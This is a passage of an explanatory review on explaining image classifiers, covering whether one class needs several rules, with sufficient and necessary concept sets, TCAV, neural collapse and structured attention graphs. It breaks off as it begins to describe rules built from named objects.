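# Does one class of an image classifier need several distinct rules? Instance-specific and generic explanations in human-named concepts

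## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom", "street" or "goldfinch". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. A person can learn very little from those numbers about why a photograph got its label. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain the label afterwards, often by finding the things in the picture that it depended on.

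An image classifier can assign two photographs to the same class for different reasons. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) blurred parts of photographs that a network had labelled "bedroom" and noted which objects, left visible by themselves, kept its "bedroom" score close to the original value. The bed was enough in some photographs, while others needed a wall and a sofa.

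Does that network have one rule for "bedroom", several, or a separate one for each photograph? A person who objects to the label on their own picture wants to know why it was given that label, while an auditor wants a summary of the whole class that is short enough to read. Vasu and colleagues connect both demands to European and British data protection law, which gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions.

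### Scores, concepts and explanations

A classifier's raw output is a row of numbers, called class scores, with one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Many systems rescale the scores so that they add up to one, and papers then call them confidence. When an image is altered, the prediction can stay the same even if its score falls by most of its value. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes an image of a washbasin that a network labelled with a confidence of 0.6. A very small part of the image, shown alone, was still labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04, because no other class scored higher.

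In this literature, a concept is a part or property of an image that people have a name for, such as "bed", "striped" or "harbour". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a precise definition is hard and lists desirable properties instead. A concept should mean something to people, and its examples should look alike. To count as important for a class, its presence should also be necessary for the correct prediction. This last requirement prejudges whether one class needs several rules. If a wall and a sofa are enough for the classifier to recognise a bedroom in one photograph, the bed is not necessary there, and "bed" no longer counts as an important concept for bedrooms.

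A network does not have to use the concepts people use. Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that a team at Oregon State University deliberately kept human vocabulary out of its explanations because people and machines may draw inferences differently. An explanation in named concepts is something of a translation that can lose or add distinctions.

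An instance-specific explanation, which many papers call local, concerns the decision on one image. A generic explanation, which papers call global or class-level, is meant to hold for all the images that get a certain label. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with chest x-rays. An instance-specific explanation would cover the decision on a particular patient's x-ray, while a generic one could be that a white spot in the lung indicates a disease.

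Instance-specific and generic explanations can need different numbers of features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects a loan applicant whose income is too low. Income alone explains this rejection, because nearly anyone with the same income would also be rejected. It is not enough to explain the model's decisions across all applicants, because they can also depend on the ratio of debt to income. Koriche and Bounia measure how well a set of features explains a decision by the probability that a random applicant with the same values for those features would get the same decision. They call this probability the local relevance of the features, and its average over all applicants the global relevance.

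"Income and debt ratio" doesn't specify which incomes lead to a yes. A generic explanation can also be a formula that specifies exactly how the factors determine the answer. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) contains one for the scene class "golf course". It starts at 3.71, adds 2.61 for grass, 1.85 for sky and 1.03 for a person, and subtracts 1.94 for a building, 1.75 for a wall and 0.87 for a road. A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall, gets 3.78. The corresponding formula for "street" gives it 5.83, so someone who has both formulas should expect the network to answer "street". A weighted-sum rule adds up weighted evidence in this way and gives a yes when the total is above some threshold.

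"All images" can also be taken more or less literally. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a generic explanation which must hold for every possible input often contains nearly all the input features, and so explains little. Researchers have therefore turned to versions that need to hold only with high probability.

### Sufficient and necessary, "and" and "or"

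A set of concepts is sufficient for a prediction if keeping that set alone preserves the prediction, or nearly all of its score. The bed is sufficient if blurring everything else leaves the "bedroom" score almost unchanged. A set is necessary if removing it, with the rest of the image in place, changes the prediction. The bed is necessary if blurring only the bed turns "bedroom" into "living room". The exact test varies between papers. Vasu and colleagues require a sufficient set to keep 95% of the original score. Kelly and Chockler's most basic test requires only that the label stay the same, so their washbasin fragment passes it but would fall far short of the 95% threshold.

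There are also different ways to remove a thing. Masking means blurring or blanking parts of the image and running the classifier again. Concept erasure edits the network's internal representation instead of the image. This representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an image before it scores the classes. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They remove the direction for "harbour" to see how this affects the class "ship".

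A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. For some ship photographs, Canizales and colleagues found that "harbour" alone was such a set. Papers use several names for minimal sufficient sets, including MSE, MSX, MSCX and "abductive explanation". A minimal contrastive set is a set whose removal changes the prediction, while removing only part of it does not.

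Bassan and colleagues distinguish "minimal" in this sense from the stricter requirement of having the fewest possible members, and the choice affects how much variety a researcher finds. One photograph might have both "bed" and "wall and sofa" as minimal sufficient sets, since neither contains the other. A researcher who requires the fewest members will report only "bed".

A classifier is monotone if adding evidence for a class never counts against that class. Vasu and colleagues observe that scores typically behave this way as more objects become visible, but Kelly and Chockler report an exception. They found a set of pixels in a photograph that was sufficient for the class "ladybug". With a few more pixels from the same photograph, the image was classified as "eft", a young newt, but the whole photograph was again classified as "ladybug".

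A conjunction joins conditions with "and", so "wall and bed" holds only when both are present. A disjunction joins conditions with "or", so "bed, or wall and sofa" holds when at least one of the alternatives does. From here on, a rule is a conjunction of concepts offered as a reason for a class. Several rules joined with "or" form a disjunction of rules, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Its coverage is the share of a class's images that at least one of the rules accounts for.

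For "bedroom", the most common rules that Vasu and colleagues found were these:

| Rule | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

"Bed" and "wall and bed" are separate rules, even though anything with a wall and a bed has a bed, because each rule records a minimal sufficient set. In the 25% of images under "wall and bed", the bed alone failed the 95% test. No photograph can therefore fall under two of the three rules that mention a bed, so those rules together account for 54% of the bedrooms.

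### Variety within an image and across images

One image may have several sufficient sets. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a goldfinch photograph with three different regions, each of which the network confidently classifies as "goldfinch" when shown alone. According to Li, about 30% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have more than one such explanation if two regions may overlap slightly.

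Different images of a class may also have different sufficient sets, or at least depend on different things. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that an older classifier's decisions for the class "horse" fell into four groups. One group depended on the horse and rider, another on the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and the other two on a copyright tag, in upright pictures and in wide ones. The differences are usually less extreme. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) describes a network that separated brown, white and black hens within the class "hen", and another that separated ice bears on ice from ice bears in water.

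Each image in a class can have several explanations without the class needing several rules, and vice versa. Suppose the head and the wing are each a sufficient set in every goldfinch photograph. Each image then has two explanations, but "head" alone covers the class. Now suppose the only sufficient set is the bed in half of the bedroom photographs and the sofa in the rest. Each image then has one explanation, but the class needs two rules. Variety within images can even reduce the number of rules a class needs, because there are more sets to choose from when looking for one that many images share.

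### What "needs several rules" can mean

Someone who says a class needs several rules may be talking about the network's computation, the shortest faithful description of its behaviour, or what a person must know to predict that behaviour.

*NPC* (2022) provides some direct evidence about the computation. It compares the internal paths by which a network reaches its decisions and sorts the images of each class into clusters with similar paths. In one case, the average similarity was 0.708 within clusters and 0.381 between clusters of the same class. Some gap is expected because clustering groups similar paths, but this one is large.

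The length of a description depends on its vocabulary and on the question it answers. "Bed or sofa" has two clauses, while "upholstered furniture" has one but also covers armchairs. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it is a dog rather than a cat. The question about bedrooms is the plain "why bedroom?". Asking "why bedroom and not living room?" would probably involve other concepts, and perhaps a different number of rules.

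Memory limits how much of an explanation a person can use. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that puts the limit at four or five interacting variables, while Kondapaneni and colleagues use the older figure of seven concepts. A list of forty rules could therefore be perfectly faithful to the classifier but too long to be useful.

Li gives a small example in which these counts differ. Six photographs belong to one class. Feature A appears in three of them and feature B in the other three, so each feature is sufficient but not necessary. A single internal unit can respond to "A or B", so the computation may run through one channel. A description in human terms still needs two clauses, unless one word covers both features. Li's team encountered this with downy woodpeckers, whose males have a red spot on the head that the females lack. The team had attached a small network that learns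 to mimic the classifier through a handful of units, and one unit responded to the red spot in males and to a different area in females.

How many rules a person needs depends on the test. A birdwatcher can predict the label on ordinary photographs without any rule, by recognising the bird, and Li warns that user studies easily mistake this for an understanding of the network. If part of the bird is covered, the same person may need to know about both features. Li's group tested people on partly covered images, each with several explanations. People who saw a single heatmap, a picture that marks the important regions, did no better than people who saw no explanation. Showing several sufficient regions raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. However, the test concerned several explanations of one image, not a list of rules for a class.

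### Three views

Researchers give roughly three answers. One is that a single explanation per class is enough, because the images of a class resemble one another inside the network. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) supports this view with the finding that photographs of cats, dogs and cars lay closest to the average activation pattern of their own class. Other researchers hold that explanation must start from the single image. Li reached this position after first trying generic explanations and finding them only as credible as the single-image explanations they were based on. Vasu and colleagues hold that a class needs a short list of rules joined by "or".

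Few authors hold any of these in pure form. Vasu and colleagues assemble their class lists from explanations of single images. Ponde and colleagues found that photographs of Turkish roads differed clearly from the average pattern for Indian roads, so one pattern does not fit every version of a thing equally well. Kondapaneni and colleagues built a method that works at both levels, a type some papers call "glocal". *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), also from Oregon State, insists on both levels and adds that a class-level explanation is not itself a rule for classifying. For example, "beak" may be the right explanation for a network that recognizes robins by beak shape, but nobody could identify a robin from that word alone.

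## The view that one account per class is enough

The case for a single account per class begins with the design of most image classifiers, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out in a compact form. Many layers of computation turn a photograph into a list of numbers, h. The last layer holds one list of weights, w, and one constant, b, for each class. The class score is then

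score = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.

The same weights therefore apply to every bedroom photograph. If one of the numbers in h has a large positive weight for "bedroom", each unit increase in that number raises the "bedroom" score by the same amount in every photograph. If h is treated as a point in space, the points where "bedroom" outscores "living room" all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the points where it outscores every other class form one connected region. The network therefore cannot have two separate regions at this layer, one for bedrooms with beds and another for bedrooms with sofas.

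A person still might not be able to state the rule in a few words, because the earlier layers do most of the computation. As in Li's example, a single number in h may stand for "bed or sofa". Even if each number stood for one object, the behaviour of a weighted sum can look like several rules. With a weight of 1 for a bed, 1 for a sofa and a threshold of 1, either object is enough.

### How close together the images of a class lie

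The argument would be much stronger if all bedrooms ended up at nearly the same point h. Papyan and colleagues found something like this for training images. They trained 480 networks, using three designs and seven standard image collections, and continued long after the networks had nearly stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this phase, the points for each class's images drew together around their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from one another, and each class's weights lined up with its average. Choosing the highest score then amounts to choosing the class with the nearest average.

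They called this neural collapse. Under it, an image counts as a bedroom if it is nearer to the average bedroom than to the average of any other class. That is about as short as a generic explanation can get, though it isn't in human terms. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes this pattern and reports that later work has tried to explain when it arises, for instance through the size of the network and the way it learns.

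The evidence is weaker for new images, however, which are the ones people mostly want explained. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network whose features collapsed for training images but not for test images. In several settings, more collapse in training went with worse performance on later tasks.

A class can also appear to collapse to a single point while the network still represents two kinds of member differently. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a dataset in pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels. The images of each merged class appeared to collapse together, but clustering based on the small differences that remained recovered the original ten classes.

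The argument has another gap. A network might recognise some bedrooms by the bed and others by the sofa, yet map both groups to the same point at the last layer. Their closeness there would not be evidence that the network used only one rule.

Ponde and colleagues recorded h for 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars from public collections. They used two networks trained on ImageNet, one in which h has 2,048 numbers and one in which it has 1,280. On several measures of distance, photographs of the same thing were closer together than photographs of different things, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. The networks put over 75% of the cats and about 90% of the dogs and cars in the right group. The five most common predictions for each group covered 89–99% of its photographs, but the range was 37–63% for microscope images and for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of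 which has a class in ImageNet.

Sleeping and standing cats differed from the average sleeping cat by nearly the same amounts, so a generic explanation of "cat" could probably leave out pose.

These results aren't quite a test of a single class. ImageNet has separate classes for different kinds of cat, each with its own weights, and Ponde and colleagues merged them into one group. They showed that things people group together lie close together. The comparison is also weak, because brown hens and white hens could form two clear groups and still lie closer to each other than to cars. The team calls the findings indicative rather than conclusive.

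### Weighted lists of concepts and words

An average point in a space of 2,048 dimensions is no use to someone who wants reasons in words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, offered an early way to get them, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst does the following:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
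2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers at a chosen layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate the slope S, the rate at which the "zebra" score changes as the numbers at that layer move in the direction v.
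5. Work out the share of zebra photographs for which the slope is positive.

As a formula,

TCAV score = (number of class images with S > 0) / (number of class images)

Any set of photographs yields a direction, though the direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

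They presented the result as an explanation of a whole class. They argued that explanations of single images can contradict one another within a class and so reduce users' trust. In well-known networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

Their best evidence comes from a case where they could check the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had relied on the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of single images correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

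At the last layer, the slope of the class score along a concept direction v is w · v for every image, so the TCAV score for v can only be 0 or 1. Scores in between can arise only at earlier layers. A score of 0.8 for stripes there means that a small step toward stripes fails to raise the zebra score for one zebra photograph in five, but the TCAV score doesn't show which ones.

Other researchers now build on TCAV and fix its weaknesses. *GCAV* (2025) shows how much TCAV scores depend on the chosen layer. For one concept, the scores averaged 0.459 across a network's layers, with a standard deviation of 0.210. The method for finding v also varies. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software trains a linear classifier by default, while a simpler variant subtracts the average of the random examples from the average of the concept examples.

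Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, found that the score for a concept that hardly matters can change from one run to the next, however many examples the analyst collects. The slopes for such a concept are close to zero, so tiny errors in v can change their sign. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a slope near zero counts as about one half. Scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 still indicate a mostly positive, neutral or negative influence.

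In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that places pictures and words in the same space. They trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP to separate malignant from benign growths, then approximated its weights as a weighted sum of 14 adjectives. For breast masses, "asymmetric" and "large" pointed most strongly to malignant, and "round" and "symmetric" to benign, which agrees with what doctors look for. For skin lesions, however, "asymmetric" pointed moderately towards benign, the opposite of what it should indicate.

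Twelve people without medical training sorted skin lesions before and after seeing the top words for that task. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. Everyone did the task without the words first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

However, the adjectives capture very little of the classifier. The cosine similarity between its real weights and the approximation was 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. Squaring these figures shows that the adjectives account for about 1% of the weight vector. The list is short, readable and partly useful to people, but it hardly explains how this classifier decides.

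*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) includes the size of that remainder in the explanation. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the class labels, and reports the share that none of them explains. Weighing the concepts together also avoids some cases where a concept is wrongly rated as important. One test used a skin-cancer network that had never seen a microscope artifact in training, and checked it on images where the artifact often appeared with melanoma. The concept vectors still gave the artifact substantial importance, and a related method gave it up to 12% of the total. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. This is probably the most careful version of the weighted list so far, though it describes a layer across all classes rather than one class.

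### A condition that every member of the class meets

A class might have many sufficient sets and still have one requirement in common. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) study such requirements in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*. A global necessary reason for a class is a condition that holds for every possible input the model assigns to that class. If a model approves loans only for male applicants, "male" is a global necessary reason for "loan", and a sign of bias. This differs from necessity in a single photograph.

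Suppose a classifier labels an image "bedroom" exactly when it detects a wall together with a bed or a sofa. "Wall and bed" and "wall and sofa" are each sufficient, and the necessary condition is "wall". A photograph with a wall but no furniture meets the necessary condition and isn't labelled a bedroom, so that condition can rule the class out but can't establish it.

A condition that is always true is trivially necessary, so Calautti and colleagues look for the tightest necessary condition. They allow only conditions that use "and" to join statements that a feature has a certain value or that two features are equal or unequal. The tightest of these conditions is in effect unique, which is the clearest formal sense in which a class has exactly one account. If two candidates covered different inputs, joining them with "and" would produce a tighter one.

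The account may be empty, though. If the example did not require a wall, so that a bed or a sofa was enough, the only condition in the language that held for every bedroom would be the trivial one. Vasu and colleagues' blurred photographs suggest that real classes can be like this, since two of the sufficient sets, "bed" and "wall and sofa", share no object. The absence of something, such as a road, might still be a common requirement.

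Allowing "or" would fix this, but Calautti and colleagues rejected it because a formula with "or" can describe any classifier perfectly by listing every input it accepts, which may take an enormous number of clauses. Their objection applies to unlimited lists and is weaker for a list of five or six rules.

Finding the tightest condition is easy for a perceptron, a classifier that compares one weighted sum with a threshold. With several layers, even checking a proposed condition is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The work is purely theoretical, with no experiments on images.

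### One set of features for all inputs

Koriche and Bounia set a looser requirement. They ask for the few features with the highest global relevance, so that inputs that agree on those features usually get the same label.

Averaging makes such a set easier to find than an explanation of one image. Imagine that beds and sofas each appear in half of all photographs, independently, and that the classifier answers "bedroom" if it detects either. Take a photograph with a sofa and no bed:

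| Features held fixed | Relevance for this photograph | Average over all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| bed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| bed and sofa | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the single photograph, fixing the absence of a bed makes the explanation worse, and then adding the sofa makes it perfect, whereas the average only rises. Bassan and colleagues proved that adding a feature never lowers the average for any classifier. A computer can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a time, stopping when any further removal would take the relevance below a chosen threshold. No smaller subset of the remaining features can then meet the threshold. This guarantee may not hold for a single image. With a threshold of 0.7, removing only the sofa from the pair in the table takes the relevance below the threshold, but removing both features does not.

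For a fixed collection of data, this search is feasible even when the classifier is a neural network, while the single-image version is NP-hard. If the features are also independent, a similar search finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. No comparable guarantee exists for one image unless P = NP.

Even when a minimal set is easier to find, there may be others. Bassan and colleagues also showed that the number of minimal sets can nearly double with each added feature. A single minimal set is guaranteed only if the features are required to determine the label with certainty.

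Koriche and Bounia object to the fixed collection of data. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, and a thousand examples cover at most 0.1% of them. A set of features chosen from so few examples may fit them but miss how the classifier behaves elsewhere, especially when features matter only together. Their method generates new combinations and runs the classifier on each. It uses the outputs to rewrite the classifier as a sum of terms, each tied to a group of features, and looks for the largest terms. The relevance of a set of features follows directly from the terms whose groups fall inside it.

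They compared this with a greedy search that adds the most helpful feature at each step. In one artificial task, a decoy feature helped on its own, while the others helped only as a complete group. Their method found the right set in all 40 runs. With room for three or more features, the greedy search took the decoy and got stuck in 28 of 30 runs. The greedy search also drew fresh inputs, 5,000 for each candidate, so the result is evidence against choosing features one at a time, while the objection to sparse data is supported only by argument.

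On real tabular data, Koriche and Bounia's method found the best possible set in 138 of 150 runs and the greedy search in 110, but the greedy search was never more than 0.018 worse than the best. For a network that judges tic-tac-toe boards, the best three squares were the centre and the two left corners. The network still gave different answers about a third of the time for two boards that agreed on all three squares.

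The method would be harder to apply to photographs. It assumes that features vary independently, but beds and walls tend to appear together, and a run with around 60 features takes several hours. As with income and debt ratio, a set of features also doesn't specify which values lead to a yes. In the bed and sofa example, the single set "bed and sofa" has a perfect relevance of 1, but a person who wants to predict the label still has to learn that either one is enough.

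## The view that explanation must start from the single image

A rule such as "a bed or a sofa" doesn't show which of the two mattered in a particular photograph. Anyone who can run the classifier can find out by covering part of the photograph and running it again. This test is the main attraction of starting from single images, and two well-known methods rely on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes copies of a picture with random regions greyed out and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's scores for them, counting the copies closest to the original most. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that looks for a few regions that keep the label at least 95% of the time when other images cover the rest of the picture. Both methods assume that a network too complex to summarize as a whole can still behave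 simply around one picture.

### How the Oregon State group came to this view

Li and his colleagues at Oregon State University began with generic explanations, statements of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". They built the small mimicking network from the woodpecker example to produce these statements. They also trained it to keep enough information to reconstruct part of the classifier's internal representation and to avoid duplicate units. Each unit stood for one feature, and heatmaps showed people where that feature appeared in each photograph.

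The small network matched the classifier's output almost perfectly, and its heatmaps helped people tell apart five similar kinds of seagull, raising their accuracy from 56% to 72%. But the features had no names, so people had only the heatmaps to learn their meaning from, and the group found that these were not always reliable. Their heatmap method had done well on a test of whether the highlighted area falls on the object. Other researchers then showed that heatmaps of this type tend to follow strong edges, regardless of the network's output. Objects usually have strong edges, so a heatmap can pass the test and still be uninformative about the decision.

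Li concluded that good generic explanations "cannot be credibly built without solid single-image explanations". This puts single-image explanations first but leaves room for a class-level account later. The conclusion applies mainly to methods that use heatmaps to show what a feature means, which TCAV does not do.

The group next worked on better heatmaps and judged them by two tests. If a heatmap is right, the class score should fall quickly when the highlighted pixels are removed, and rise quickly when they are added to a blurred copy of the image. The new heatmaps exposed a serious fault in a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest x-rays. For some patients, a printed character in the corner of the x-ray was enough for a positive result. Removing such characters from the data made later networks work much better on new x-rays.

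The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. In a photograph of a school bus, a small region was enough for a confident classification, yet the score stayed high when that region was removed. The network must have been able to use other parts of the image as well, and a single heatmap could not show both possibilities.

### Searching for sufficient sets

Shitole and colleagues, who belonged to the same group, set out to find these alternatives systematically. They divided each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and looked for minimal sufficient sets of patches. If f(S) is the network's confidence in the original class when only the patches in S are visible, and f(x) is its confidence for the whole photograph, S must meet two conditions:

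f(S) ≥ 0.9 · f(x), and f(T) < 0.9 · f(x) for every smaller set T inside S

Forty-nine patches have more than 500 trillion combinations, far too many to try. Shitole and colleagues therefore used beam search, a standard shortcut that builds up several candidates at once and drops the weakest at each step:

1. Make a heatmap of the photograph and average it over each patch, so that every patch has a weight.
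2. Start with the w patches that have the highest weights, each as a set of its own. The number w is called the beam width.
3. Extend each set by one patch, trying in turn the 15 highest-weighted patches that it doesn't yet contain. With a width of 3, this gives up to 45 candidates.
4. Run the network on each candidate, with all other patches black, and record its confidence in the original class.
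5. Keep the w candidates with the highest confidence and return to step 3, until they reach 90% of the original confidence.

The search still uses a heatmap, but only to decide which patches to try. A poor heatmap can therefore make the search miss a sufficient set, but not accept an insufficient one. Growing sets this way doesn't guarantee that they are minimal, because a patch added early may become unnecessary later. Vasu and colleagues added a final step to their version of the search to remove unnecessary patches.

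Shitole and colleagues also tried a more limited search of combinations of only the ten highest-weighted patches. The searches are slower than producing a heatmap. On one graphics processor, a beam search took about 11 seconds per photograph with a width of 3 and 28 seconds with a width of 15, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method.

### How many sufficient sets a photograph has

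The main experiment used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and one network, VGGNet. VGGNet dates from 2014, so the numbers may not carry over to current classifiers. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) counted about seven sets per image for a VGG network and ten or eleven for some newer networks, including overlapping sets.

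For about 80% of the images, VGGNet needed ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture, to classify them. When Shitole and colleagues chose the patches by heatmap alone, ten were enough for only about half of the images, so heatmaps often missed a sufficient set of that size.

Counting the sets is harder, because many of them may be near-copies that differ by one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a classifier outputs yes if at least half of a picture is green, and the picture is entirely green. If 24 green patches out of 49 are enough, any 24 patches form a minimal sufficient set, which makes about 63 trillion sets for a classifier with one very short rule. At most two of these sets can be chosen without any patch in common.

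Shitole and colleagues dealt with this by counting only sets that shared no patches, or at most one:

| Search | Mean number of sets, none shared | Images with only one | Mean number of sets, one patch shared | Images with only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten patches | 1.56 | 87% | 3.16 | 79% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 1.72 | 84% | 4.18 | 65% |
| Beam search, width 15 | 1.87 | 79% | 4.51 | 59% |

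Despite its title, *One Explanation is Not Enough* found only one sufficient set for 79–87% of the photographs when sets could not overlap, and for most photographs even when sets could share one patch. Wider searches found more sets, so some photographs with only one known set may have others that the search missed.

The averages also do not fit the percentages. For the widest search without overlap, Shitole and colleagues report that the most common number of sets is two, which cannot be right if 79% of the images had only one set. The average of 1.87 is also too high, since they report two sets for only 15% of the images, three for 2% and four for 1%.

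Chockler and colleagues independently ran the Oregon State program on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a different network, ResNet-50, using the same 90% threshold and no overlap. About 70% of the photographs had one sufficient set and 30% had more, with an average of about 1.5 sets per photograph. This supports the earlier figures showing that most photographs have only one set, though the majority here is smaller.

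Chockler and colleagues have two objections to the program. Its fixed grid can miss sets that do not line up with the squares, and it accepts a region that keeps 90% of the original confidence even if another class now scores higher. For example, a photograph labelled "racket" with a confidence of 0.30 might contain a region that scores 0.28 for "racket" and 0.40 for something else. The second problem was small at the 90% threshold, where the original class still came first for 94% of the regions. Chockler and colleagues' own program has no fixed grid and requires the original class to come first. It found more than one non-overlapping set in 48% of the same photographs, so the fixed grid probably caused the first program to miss some alternatives.

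One of their examples shows why the extra sets can matter to someone checking a classifier. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient sets contained part of the racket, but a third showed part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident about the shorts. Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have thought the network was working properly.

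### Structured attention graphs

A list of overlapping regions is hard to take in, so Shitole and colleagues arranged them in a diagram called a structured attention graph. They first choose three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, the diagram shows every version of it with one patch removed and the network's confidence for each version. They then remove another patch from each of these, and stop following a branch once the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence from one level to the next means the removed patch mattered in that combination.

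In one case, VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The graph traced the mistake to a fence that looked like a cart, and to the fence's reflection. The network's confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83% with both visible and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection was not enough by itself. A heatmap could have marked both areas, but it could not have shown how the network combined them.

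### Whether the graphs help people

The accuracy figures that Li reports come from a 100-person study in two parts. In the first, Shitole and colleagues divided 60 engineering students into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, one at a time, each with two partly covered copies, and had to choose the copy for which the network would be more confident in its original label. They answered first without help, then again with either a structured attention graph or a heatmap from one of two methods.

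| Explanation shown | Mean correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| Heatmap from I-GOS, the group's own method | 5.4 |
| Heatmap from Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

Guessing would give about 5. People with the graphs were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while people with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

The other 40 people used reduced versions of the graph. In the full version, clicking on one of the two covered copies highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Li reports that without this feature, accuracy fell to 66%, still significantly better than with heatmaps. A second group kept the feature but saw only the three sufficient sets, without the smaller sets below them. They also did significantly worse than people with the full graph. Those three sets are much like the if-then rules that Ribeiro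 and colleagues produce, so a plain list of alternatives seems to leave out useful information about how far the score falls when part of an alternative is missing.

The study probably makes the graphs look more useful than they would be on most ImageNet photographs, because a single heatmap is weakest on images with several explanations. The task also suited the graphs unusually well. They show the network's confidence on partly covered copies of a photograph, and the questions were about other partly covered copies of the same photograph. People took about 70% longer with the graphs than with heatmaps, and an earlier version without the interactive feature took even longer and brought no improvement.

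### Patches have no names

In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) accept that a photograph can have several sufficient sets but point out that each set explains only that photograph. A patch is a position in a grid, so the patch in the third row and fourth column might contain a goldfinch's head in one photograph and a branch in the next. Two photographs in which the network recognises a goldfinch by its head can have sufficient sets with no patch in common because one bird sits further to the left. Counting which patches recur across the class would mostly show where birds tend to appear in the photographs.

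So neither the number of sufficient sets per photograph nor their positions can show how many rules a class needs. This limitation follows from the decision by Li's group to do without human vocabulary. Vasu and colleagues similarly object that the regions highlighted by heatmaps and LIME have no shared meaning, so they can't be combined reliably. *Beyond Local Explanations* argues that pooling explanations requires a common set of names for objects or their parts, so that "head" in one photograph can count as the same reason as "head" in another.

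## The view that a class needs a short list of rules

When explanations of single photographs use a common set of names, researchers can pool them and look for reasons that recur across a class. Vasu and Tadepalli (2024), in *Global Explanations for Image Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, hypothesized that sets of relevant objects can explain how a network classifies a complex scene. They summarized each class with singular value decomposition, which reduces a large table of numbers to a few weighted patterns. Later work from the same Oregon State group replaced the patterns with readable rules, such as "bed, or wall and sofa".

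*Beyond Local Explanations* (August 2025) and the paper by Vasu and colleagues (January 2026) develop this approach. *CFIRE* (2025), a similar method for numerical data, also merges explanations of single inputs into one disjunction of rules per class, but its conditions are ranges of values, such as an income between two amounts.

### From patches to named objects

The Oregon State team kept the search that Shitole and colleagues had used but replaced the 49 squares with the objects or parts in the photograph, each with an outline and a name.

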